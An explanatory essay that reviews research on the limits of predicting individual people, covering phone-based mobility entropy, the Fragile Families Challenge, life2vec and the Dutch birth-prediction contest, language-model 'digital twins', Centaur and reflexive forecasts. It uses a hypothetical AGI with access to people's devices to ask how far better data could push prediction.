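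Their answer was 93%, an upper limit on how often a method could correctly predict a person's location using only the record of where that person had been. The paper did not predict anyone's location. A press story reposted by KDnuggets, *Barabasi* (2010), turned this limit into a claim that Albert-László Barabási, one of the researchers, could predict anyone's location "with an average 93 percent accuracy".

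The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If someone may be in several places, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

S = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who is equally likely to be in any of 64 places has an entropy of log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Someone who spends half her time at home, a quarter at work and a quarter at the gym has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If we also know the order of her movements, the entropy falls further. For example, if she always goes home after the gym, we know where she will go next whenever she is at the gym.

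Song and colleagues estimated how much uncertainty remains about a phone user's location once the whole sequence of earlier places is known. For a typical user it was 0.8 bits, the same as for a choice between 2^0.8 = 1.74 equally likely places. They had to fill in many gaps in the records, because the typical user made no call in about 70% of the hours. Their method worked well when they checked it on 100 users with complete hourly records.

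### From entropy to maximum accuracy

The Fano relation connects entropy with accuracy, and Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, derive it step by step. The best method always names the most probable place. If it is right with probability Π, the other N − 1 places share the remaining probability, 1 − Π. The uncertainty is greatest when they share it equally, so

S ≤ −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

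The first two terms measure the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The last term measures the uncertainty about where the person is if the guess is wrong. For someone who moves between 50 places, log₂ 49 is about 5.61, which gives these values:

| Accuracy of the best method (Π) | Highest possible entropy |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.03 bits |
| 92.6% | 0.80 bits |
| 95% | 0.57 bits |

A method could be right 95% of the time only if the person's entropy were at most 0.57 bits. The typical user's entropy was 0.8 bits, which limits accuracy to 92.6%. The number of places changes this limit only slightly, from 91.4% with 22 places to 93.0% with 76.

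The true limit can be far lower, because the relation assumes the most favourable pattern of uncertainty. Suppose we know exactly where someone will be for one hour in five, and for the other four he is equally likely to be in either of two places. His entropy is 0.8 × 1 bit = 0.8 bits, the same as before, but the best method would be right only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time.

Song and colleagues also found a lower limit by guessing that each person would be near the mast where they had most often been at that hour of the week. This guess was right about 70% of the time, so the best possible method would be right between 70% and 93% of the time. The guess was most accurate at night, at about 90%, and least accurate around lunchtime and in the early evening, when people travel. People spent 60% of their time at their two most visited places, typically home and work. Even a method that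 was right 93% of the time would be wrong for 1.7 hours a day, probably during many of the hours when people are travelling.

The 93% figure is itself uncertain. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) argues that the method used to estimate entropy usually gives too high a value for short records, which would make the calculated limit too low.

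An AGI cannot exceed the true limit through intelligence alone, but it could with more data. With access to a phone, it could read the owner's calendar, and the 93% limit would not apply to predictions that used the calendar.

### Staying put and going somewhere new

Much of this predictability comes from people staying where they are. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, analysed phone locations from 604 participants in a Danish study, most of them students. They first divided time and space about as coarsely as the 2010 study had, then asked only where people would go next when they moved. Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016), in *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, asked the same question about 454 participants in the same study, defining a place as an area about the size of a large building.

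| Question | Calculated limit | Accuracy achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Which mast will the person be near this hour? (Song and colleagues) | 93% | 70% |
| Which 1.7 km square will the person be in next hour? (Ikanovic and Mollgaard) | 95.5% | 88.3% |
| Which place will the person go to next? (Ikanovic and Mollgaard) | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Which place will the person go to next? (Cuttone and colleagues) | 68% | under 45% |

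The 88.3% in the second row came from guessing that the person would not move. The 39.8% for the next place came from a model that predicted the person would go wherever they had most often gone from their current place.

Much of the difficulty in predicting people's movements comes from visits to new places. Cuttone and colleagues found that 20% to 25% of moves were to a place the person had not yet visited during the study, and that people visited about 70% of their places only once. A method that chooses from a list of earlier places fails on every first visit. The researchers also trained a model to predict whether the next stop would be somewhere new. It identified 65% of these visits, but only 30% of its predictions of a new place were right, compared with at least 20% for random guessing. The participants were students, who may explore more than other people, so these figures may understate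 how predictable someone with a fixed workplace is.

Coarser predictions come much closer to the limit. In *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, Lu, Wetter and colleagues studied 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire and calculated a limit of 88%. For one of the two types of movement pattern they identified, simple models were right 87% of the time. Cuttone and colleagues point out that these models only had to predict the prefecture, an area like a county, where a person would be at the end of the day.

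### Routines and departures from them

A system can predict a person's movements correctly nearly every day and still miss the ones an observer most wants to know about. Suppose a civil servant goes straight home after work on 95 days out of 100 and secretly meets a journalist on the other five. A system that always predicts "home" is right 95% of the time but never predicts a meeting. To predict the meetings, it would need data that distinguish those five days from the rest.

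Personality scores would hardly help predict someone's movements. Extraversion describes how a person tends to behave across many occasions, so it is a poor guide to where they will go next Friday. In the Danish study, it was the only one of the five main personality traits clearly related to how predictable someone's next place was. Extraverts were slightly harder to predict, but the correlation was only −0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the differences in predictability between people.

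Other people's phones would be more useful. *Predicting Next Useful Location With Context-Awareness* (2024) cites an estimate that regular routines explain 50% to 70% of people's movements and social relationships another 10% to 30%. An AGI with access to everyone's phones could read the messages that arrange a meeting and see the journalist set off for the same café. Counting calls and texts barely improved Cuttone and colleagues' predictions, but they did not read the texts, and they suggest that email and calendars might help.

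More intelligence would help a system find such plans, including those people mention only indirectly. It would help much less when the reason for a departure has not arisen yet. If a child breaks an arm at school at 11, nothing on her father's phone at 9 shows that he will spend the afternoon in a hospital.

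## Life outcomes: the Fragile Families Challenge and life2vec

A child's broken arm can make a forecast for one afternoon wrong, but a forecast covering several years has to allow for many more future events, such as losing a job, falling ill or meeting a future spouse. Researchers have tested such long-range forecasts on families they followed for 15 years and on the government records of whole countries.

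### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study follows thousands of American children born in large cities around the year 2000. Interviewers questioned the parents when each child was born and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also questioned the children and their teachers, visited homes, and tested the children's vocabulary and reading.

In 2017 the study had collected but not yet released its data for age 15. Before the release, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran a contest, which they reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave researchers data on 4,242 families from the child's birth to age 9, with 12,942 variables for each family. The researchers also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest. In total, 160 teams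 submitted valid predictions.

The last column of the table shows how much the best model reduced the typical error from guessing the average for everyone.

| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² on held-out data | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Child's school grades | about 0.2 | 11% |
| Household's material hardship | about 0.2 | 11% |
| Child's perseverance ("grit") | about 0.05 | 3% |
| Eviction from the home | about 0.05 | 3% |
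| Main caregiver losing a job | about 0.05 | 3% |
| Main caregiver taking part in job training | about 0.05 | 3% |

Salganik and colleagues compared these results with a simple model that used only four variables: the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age 9. The best entries were only somewhat better than this model, and many were worse.

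The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than even the best predictions were to the actual outcomes, so combining them helped little. Nearly all the teams made errors on the same families, mostly those with an unusual outcome such as an eviction. Xu and colleagues note that the models assigned similar probabilities of such an event to families who experienced it and families who did not.

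All 160 teams failed in the same way, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the result. But the contest tested only six outcomes, and teams had to predict them six years ahead using data from about 2,000 families. The organisers had also removed genetic and geographic data to protect privacy. Other data could have supported better predictions.

### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model predicted. The person leading each interview did not know the child's grades.

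Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into two parts. Since a model has to make the same prediction for all children with identical data, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the group's average. This gives

average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the average squared difference between each child's outcome and the group's average. Learning error is the squared difference between the model's prediction and that average.

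Suppose four children with identical data have grade averages of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0, on a scale from 1 to 4. Their average is 3.0, so the irreducible error is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.625. If the model predicts 2.6 for each child, the learning error is 0.4² = 0.16 and the total is 0.785. A better method or data on more families could remove the 0.16, but reducing the 0.625 would require data that distinguish the four children.

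The interviews suggested three reasons why children with similar data end up with different grades. One is that something important happens after data collection ends. Bella had a stable childhood, but her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella then began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. Charles took online classes. During the term that counted for the study, he took them in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average was 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

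The survey sometimes left out things that already mattered. When Lola was young, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning, and her grandparents' address got her into a better school. Her grade average was predicted to be 3.04 but was 3.75.

A survey can also measure the right thing too coarsely. At age 9, Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four answers. In the interview, she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. The model treated her like every other child who chose that answer and predicted a GPA of 2.71, but her actual GPA was 1.25.

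These explanations are plausible, but people can find a reason for almost any outcome once they know it, and other children lose a father without their grades falling. Forty families chosen for their surprising results also can't show how much of the total error comes from each source, and Lundberg and colleagues did not measure how much of that error is irreducible.

The word "irreducible" can also mislead, because error is irreducible only for a particular set of data. If the survey had asked about neighbours, a model might have been able to remove some of Lola's irreducible error. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects to a fixed division between reducible and irreducible error for this reason, arguing that research is rapidly removing some kinds of error. A low score in the Challenge therefore does not prove that an AGI with better data would also score low.

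### life2vec

Danish researchers had much more data and reached a more optimistic conclusion. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), by Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, describes life2vec, a model trained on records of work, income and hospital visits in Denmark from 2008 to 2015. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network that chatbots use, and it processes the sequence of events in a person's life like text.

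Each record becomes a short "sentence" of tokens. A month's pay might produce one token each for the industry, the town, the job and the income, which the researchers divided into 100 levels. A hospital visit produces a token for the diagnosis, which falls into one of 704 categories. Every sentence also includes the person's age and the date, and the sentences run in date order, up to a total of 2,560 tokens.

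In the first stage of training, the researchers hid some of the tokens and had the model fill them in. They also had it detect sequences with swapped events. From this training alone, the model learned to put the 100 income levels in the right order, although each started as an arbitrary symbol. In the second stage, the researchers trained it to predict who would die in the four years after 1 January 2016.

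Savcisens and colleagues measured success with a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect yes-or-no predictions. life2vec scored 0.41, which was 11% better than the simpler models they compared it with. The square of 0.41 is 0.17, about the same as the best R² in the Fragile Families Challenge. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the Danish score is not evidence that lives become highly predictable once a model has records on millions of people.

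Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* gave the public a much higher figure, reporting that the model was more than 78% accurate at predicting deaths. This is probably balanced accuracy, which the supplement to the journal version, *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), lists among its results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deaths predicted correctly and the share of survivals predicted correctly. It gives deaths and survivals equal weight, as if half the people in the test had died.

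Very few people between 35 and 65 die within four years. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 do, and the model correctly classifies 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive.

| | Die | Survive |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts death | 780 | 21,780 |
| Model predicts survival | 220 | 77,220 |

Only 3.5% of the model's death predictions would be correct. Its overall accuracy would be 78%, compared with 99% for predicting that everyone survives. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more deaths. According to Scientific American, life2vec did significantly better in the study than a guess that everyone survives. But Matthew Salganik, who led the Fragile Families Challenge, told the magazine that it is hard to determine exactly how well the model does relative to reality.

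A doctor could still use the model to decide whom to examine first, since people in the first row of this example are about 12 times as likely to die as people in the second. But that ratio compares groups, and the supplement warns against using the model to judge individuals.

Savcisens and colleagues also looked at five people who died although the model had rated their risk as very low. Two died in accidents, one of a heart attack, one of brain cancer and one of cervical cancer. Better medical data might have revealed the cancers and perhaps the heart disease, but it could hardly have predicted the accidents.

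### Predicting who will have a child

Researchers have since tested a version of life2vec against other methods in PreFer, a Dutch contest to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to 2020. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), which set out the plan for the contest, calls the survey data "wide" and the government registers "long". The survey covered fairly few people but many subjects, including their health, values and relationships. The registers cover everyone in the country, with records of work, income, education, housing and family going back to about 1995.

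The results appeared in September 2026. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, report that 147 researchers took part.

| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes | 1,382 | 5.9 million |
| Share who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Share of those people whom the best model found | 66% | 64% |
| Share of its predicted births that were right | 91% | 55% |
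| F1 score | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The F1 score combines the two rows above it and equals 1 for a perfect model. The formula is F1 = 2pr ÷ (p + r), where p is the share of predicted births that were right and r is the share of people with a new child whom the model identified.

Births are more common in the survey group, which makes a high F1 score easier to reach. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, slightly above the register model's. When they tested both models on the same people, the register model still did no better than the survey model, even though it was trained on data from about 4 million people.

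The survey's great advantage was a question about whether people intended to have a child. A model that used only the answer to that question scored 0.64, and most of the teams' survey models scored no higher. Predictions from decades of official records on a whole population were about as good as predictions from that one answer.

More advanced methods did not help either. A version of life2vec and a fine-tuned large language model both scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below the winner, an established method that combines many decision trees. The teams built these models in 2024, so newer language models might do better. But the top five register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child, which suggests that the records contained little that could predict those births.

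Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error comes from chance. If a couple trying to have a child has a 20% chance of conceiving each month, the chance that they have not conceived after a year is 0.8¹², or about 7%. The researchers simulated predictions based on perfect knowledge of people's plans, leaving only conception, miscarriage and failed contraception to chance. The best possible F1 score for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception.

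The best real score was 0.76, so chance in reproduction explains only part of the failure. Better data could close some of the gap, but the ceiling is uncertain. The simulated people never change their minds or separate, which pushes the ceiling too high. Some of what the simulation treats as luck may depend on biology that doctors could one day measure, which would push the ceiling too low.

### A language model trained on German lives

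The best recent result for a large language model comes from Germany. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) further trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the histories of about 65,000 people. The model was tested on predicting the next recorded event in a person's life, such as a marriage, a change of job or a diagnosis, from their history up to a random point.

The model predicted the next event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method. Its lead was much larger when the prediction also had to include the person's age at the event, at 35.3% compared with 15.0%. When the next event was death, the model predicted it 29.8% of the time, about three times as often as the best conventional method.

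Some of these events are easy to predict because institutions set their order. For example, the end of military service nearly always follows its start. When Liu and colleagues shuffled people's events and removed the dates, the model put about 96% of pairs back in the right order. Its predictions of when a particular future event would happen were less accurate, with an average error of 4.2 years. An AGI could probably improve on this, but it could know that someone will marry and then have children without knowing much about whom they will marry or when.

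### Would an AGI's extra data be enough?

An AGI with access to everyone's devices would have far more data than any of these researchers. That could mean data on more people or more facts about each person, which have different effects. Adding people reduces only learning error, and in PreFer the register model gained very little after the first 100,000 people. An AGI that already had records on a million Dutch adults would probably learn little about births from similar records on a billion others.

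More facts about each person can reduce irreducible error but also make learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 variables in the Fragile Families Challenge had only two values, the number of possible combinations would have 3,896 digits. Almost every child is therefore unique, and a model has to learn which differences matter. Lundberg and colleagues doubt that experts know enough about lives to specify those differences for the model.

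An AGI might have enough knowledge to predict life outcomes. LifeSentence could learn from 65,000 people rather than the millions life2vec used because its language model already contained general knowledge, such as how an apprenticeship relates to a vocational certificate. A system with much better general knowledge could reduce learning error further, and could also read information that surveys don't record. Messages between Lola's mother and the neighbour would have revealed the help with school, and messages between partners would often reveal that they were trying for a child.

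People's plans still do not always match what happens. Of 337 women in the Dutch survey who had a partner and did not expect another child, 12 had a child within three years. People may also change their plans when they hear what a system has predicted for them.

An AGI could also keep updating its forecasts. It would have learned of the death of Bella's father within hours, and it might have noticed Charles playing games during lessons weeks before his grades came out. This would make it much better than the Challenge's models at predicting the next school term. Lundberg and colleagues expect that forecasts over a very short period, such as a day, could be an exception to their pessimism. But an update after the father's death could not improve a forecast made when Bella was nine.

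Chance meetings are harder to predict. Suppose two strangers will marry because they sit next to each other on a train. An AGI that follows both phones could see that they have booked the same train. Whether they talk may depend on which seats are free, whether one is wearing headphones and whether a delay gives them something to complain about. To predict the marriage years ahead, the AGI would have to foresee all of this before either stranger had planned the journey.

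### How small errors grow

Better measurement should let an AGI see further ahead, but in some systems it gains surprisingly little time. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, even when fixed laws determine everything that happens. The weather is the best-known example. If a measurement is slightly wrong at the start, the error after a time t is

error = initial error × e^(λt)

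The number λ (lambda), called the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. A forecast remains useful until the error reaches the largest size that its user can tolerate. Solving the equation for that time T gives

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error ÷ initial error)

Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, so λ = ln 2 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.35 per day, and that an error of more than 3.2 degrees makes the forecast useless.

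| Initial error | Time until the forecast is useless |
|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | 10 days |
| 0.0001 degrees | 30 days |
| 0.0000001 degrees | 50 days |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement adds 20 days. More intelligence would not change λ, which is a property of the weather. The figures in this table are too high, because very small errors grow faster than large ones in the real atmosphere. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks.

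In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of everything in nature, and for which nothing would be uncertain. In a chaotic system, such an intellect could predict indefinitely far ahead only if its initial error were exactly zero. An AGI that read every sensor on Earth would still start with some error.

The formula holds for chaotic systems while the error is small, but applying it to a human life is only an analogy. Nobody has measured λ for a life, and a life has no single quantity, like a temperature, whose error doubles at a steady rate. A late train can change two people's lives, but most small differences fade because jobs, leases and school terms keep people in their routines. Someone who misses a bus usually takes the next one and spends the day at the same desk. life2vec identified a smaller share of the deaths that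 came later in its four-year period, so its forecasts got worse with time, but that doesn't show that the errors grew exponentially.

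## Answers and choices: language models that imitate individuals

Far fewer chance events can upset a forecast of what someone will answer in the next minute than a forecast of the next four years. Since 2024, researchers have tested such short-range forecasts by giving a language model information about a particular person and having it answer questions or make choices as that person would. The result is sometimes called a simulation or a digital twin, but it is usually an ordinary language model with a long description of the person in its input.

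### A thousand simulated Americans

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer questioned each of them for two hours about their life, family, work, health, money and politics, and their answers averaged about 6,500 words. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and living conditions, and took a personality test, five economic games and five experiments. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the whole interview transcript as input and told it to imitate that person.

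The best-known result is that the simulations were 85% accurate on the survey, but they chose the same answer as the person only 68.85% of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. The 85% is the ratio of the two figures:

68.85 ÷ 81.25 ≈ 0.85

The adjustment is reasonable, because people's inconsistency causes some of the model's errors. But a model's accuracy could exceed 81.25%. Suppose a woman has an 80% chance of saying "yes" each time she is asked a particular question. Two of her answers will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time. An AGI could therefore predict people's answers better than people repeat them, though not perfectly.

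Some survey questions were easy because they asked for facts that come up in an interview. GPT-4o was right about the sex of 99% of participants and the marital status of 97%, but right only 47% of the time about whether they thought most people can be trusted. In a 2026 revision, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues removed 27 questions that closely resembled interview questions. GPT-4o scored 65.6% on the other 150.

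### Games with real money

The economic games tested what people do rather than what they say about themselves. In the dictator game, for example, a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. Participants could earn up to $10 from their choices.

In 2024, Park and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.66 between the simulations' choices and the participants'. This figure compares each person's pattern of choices across the five games. People are typically more generous in some games than in others, so a model can score well by predicting the typical choice in each game. It is harder to predict which people will be more generous than others in the same game. On that measure, GPT-4o's correlations were only 0.03 to 0.12, so its predictions accounted for at most 1.4% of the differences between people.

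The 2026 revision used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reached a similar result. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations based on interviews were wrong by 0.28 on average, the same error as predicting that everyone would make the average choice in each game. The participants' choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21, so people were consistent enough to be predicted better. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

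### The Columbia digital twins

A group at Columbia University built twins from questionnaires instead of interviews. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes the group's public dataset of 2,058 Americans, who each answered about 500 questions in four rounds. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the first twins were about 72% accurate, or 88% after the same kind of adjustment for people's consistency, which is close to the Stanford result.

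Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then gave these twins a much harder test. The team also included Toubia, so it had no obvious reason to make the dataset look bad. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods, and 1,784 of them took part. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

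| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Correlation between people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1 with those facts and about 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Because the accuracy measure gives partial credit, even random answers score 0.629. For example, if someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.002, which could easily be chance. The correlation rose more clearly, to 0.197, but at that level the twins accounted for at most 4% of the differences between people on a typical question.

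Peng and colleagues illustrate how correlation can rise without accuracy improving. In their example, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only the demographics predicts 3 for both. Twins with more information predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are wrong by one point, but the twins' predictions put the two people in the right order.

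On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. The twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly when the people they imitated did not. Greater intelligence does not automatically fix this, because a system that can answer correctly must still predict which mistake a particular person will make.

Park and colleagues tested their newer simulations for the same problems. Simulations given both interviews and survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time, so they captured some of what distinguishes one person from another. The Stanford and Columbia results probably differ partly because of the questions. The Stanford simulations could use a person's other answers to the same survey, while the Columbia twins had to answer questions on new subjects, which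 is closer to predicting how someone will react to an unfamiliar situation. Park and two co-authors founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, after they had collected the data and done the first analyses.

### What stronger models changed

The table shows how often GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5, released more than two years apart, each matched the person's answers to the 150 survey questions.

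| Information given to the model | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and politics | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |

Accuracy for individuals has therefore risen by about four percentage points. Participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers, and the best simulations in the table closed about 40% of the remaining gap to that level. But accuracy rose almost as much for simulations that had only demographic facts. Compared with those simulations, having the full set of personal information raised accuracy by 12.1 points with GPT-4o and 12.4 with Opus 5.5. The newer model is better at predicting what a certain kind of person would say, but hardly any better at using information about one individual.

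More reasoning did not measurably improve accuracy either, even though Opus 5.5 wrote 12 times as much text per prediction at its highest setting as at its medium setting. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. An AGI that read private messages could collect as many words as the full interview within a week or so, but these results suggest that more words of the same kind would soon improve predictions very little.

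Training on other people's answers to the same questions worked better. It raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model much smaller than the leading ones, from 69.0% to 75.2%, which is higher than Opus 5.5's score. An AGI with records on billions of people could use this method for any question or choice that many of them had already faced. The method would help less with a decision that hardly anyone had faced.

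Other tests show less progress. The Columbia researchers also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, but the best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its random variation switched off. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models that had read a person's writing could fill in a personality questionnaire as that person would. Most models' answers stayed close to those they would give for anybody, and the clearest exception was GPT-4, an old model.

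All of these twins relied on what people wrote or said for researchers, but records of behaviour may be more useful. Park and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Omar Shaikh and others, including two members of their own team, in which a model used recordings of people's everyday computer use to predict their later behaviour. They describe its predictions as accurate, with confidence levels that matched how often it was right. Such recordings are much closer to the data an AGI would get from people's devices, so the questionnaire results may underestimate what it could predict.

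### Centaur: ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a model, Centaur, specifically to predict people's choices. They converted the records of 160 psychology experiments into text, including the instructions, what participants saw and what they chose. This collection, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. They then trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, to predict each choice from the text before it. According to their results, published in *Nature* in 2025, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in nearly all the experiments.

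This is a prediction one step ahead. When Centaur predicts someone's twentieth choice, it has usually seen the previous nineteen, and people often repeat themselves. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) also had Centaur carry out whole tasks alone. In one task, the worse of two options becomes the better one partway through, and people gradually switch to it. Centaur predicted real people's choices well in tasks from its training, but when it made the choices itself, they lacked typical human patterns such as this switch. On a card-sorting task outside its training, it also predicted people's choices less well than a specialised model.

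Critics suspect that Centaur has learned the patterns in the data without understanding the tasks. Researchers at Zhejiang University in China replaced the original instructions of some tasks with an instruction to always give a particular answer. A participant who understood the new instruction would have followed it, but Centaur often still gave the answers people had given under the original ones. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur never takes part in an experiment, because it only reads a story about one and predicts how the story continues.

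That objection is stronger against Centaur as a theory of the mind than as a means of prediction, because a system doesn't have to think like a person to predict one. *Zenon's Demon* accepts that such models may become increasingly accurate. But a model that relies on patterns from familiar tasks is likely to fail when the situation changes, and the card-sorting result is some evidence of this. Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins did worse with Centaur than with GPT, though they note that Centaur's older base model or the format of their questions may explain the difference.

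### Predicting a group but not its members

Suppose ten people vote on a proposal. Voters 1 to 7 are in favour and voters 8 to 10 are against. One simulation predicts that voters 1 to 3 will be against and everyone else in favour. Its total of seven votes in favour is right, but it is right about only four of the ten people. Another simulation predicts that all ten will be in favour. It is right about seven people, but its total is three too high.

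A model can predict a group's average accurately even when its predictions for individuals are poor, because individual errors can cancel out. If its predictions on a 100-point scale are typically wrong by 20 points, in random directions, its average for 10,000 people will typically be wrong by 20 ÷ √10,000 = 0.2 points.

Averaging the answers of many simulated people cancels their errors only if the errors are independent. Language models tend to make the same mistake about many people, and adding more simulated people doesn't remove it. In the Columbia studies, the twins' average answer differed from the real average by about a third of the usual spread between people. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten real people would give about as good an estimate.

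Park and colleagues compared their simulations with an ordinary nationwide survey from 2022. The survey was closer to the overall distribution of the participants' answers. On a typical question, about 7% of its answers would have had to change to match that distribution, compared with 11% for the best Opus 5.5 simulations. But the survey was much worse at predicting individuals' answers. Its most common answer matched a participant's answer 56% of the time, while the simulations were right 72% of the time on the same questions.

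A system can also predict group behaviour without any data on the group's members. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes one that uses no interviews or individual training records and runs on a laptop. It correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in 84.3% of cases, compared with 80.9% for Opus 5.5. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) simulated a game of cooperation between neighbours in a network. The simulated players reproduced how overall cooperation developed but not the variety of strategies that real players used. A government may therefore be able to predict how a region will react to a new tax without access to anyone's phone, but doing so would not show that it can predict how any one resident will react.

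### When people learn of a prediction

In all these tests, the participants never saw the model's predictions about them. Someone who sees a prediction can react to it. The British brain scientist Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that this limits prediction even if the brain works like a machine.

Suppose that scientists examine Nora's brain and calculate that she will choose tea. If she believes their prediction, her brain changes, because a belief is part of the brain's physical state. The calculation was about a brain without that belief, so it may no longer hold. The scientists could instead look for a prediction that allows for her believing it. That prediction would come true if she believed it. But if she rejected it, her brain would not be in the state that the calculation assumed, so she would not be making a mistake. MacKay concluded that there is no prediction of her choice that she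 would be wrong to reject.

MacKay accepted that the scientists could still be right if they kept the prediction to themselves. They might even tell Nora that she will choose tea, predict how she will react and secretly write down "coffee". His argument is therefore about what Nora has to believe, and does not show that others cannot predict her choice. Many predictions also stay correct after people hear them. For example, most people who are told that they will eat lunch tomorrow will still do so.

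Economists had already studied a related problem with public forecasts. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but each point by which the forecast exceeds 50% costs her half a point, because some of her supporters stay at home. If p is the published forecast in per cent, the result is

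f(p) = 60 − 0.5 × (p − 50) = 85 − 0.5p

A forecast of 60% would be wrong because it would produce a result of 55%. A correct forecast has to satisfy f(p) = p, which gives p = 85 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 56.7%. Such a point always exists if f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The result cannot be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0% to 100%. To find this point, the forecaster has to know how people will react.

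A forecaster who doesn't know this can try to learn it by publishing each result as the next forecast. In the example, 60% leads to 55%, then 57.5%, then 56.25%, and the forecasts settle at 56.7%. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied this process for machine learning systems whose predictions influence the data they later learn from. They call a system performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data that its own predictions produce, and worked out when repeated retraining leads to such a point. One condition is that the data must not react too strongly to the predictions. If each extra point in the forecast lowered the candidate's result by two points instead of half a point, the forecasts would swing further and further from the correct one.

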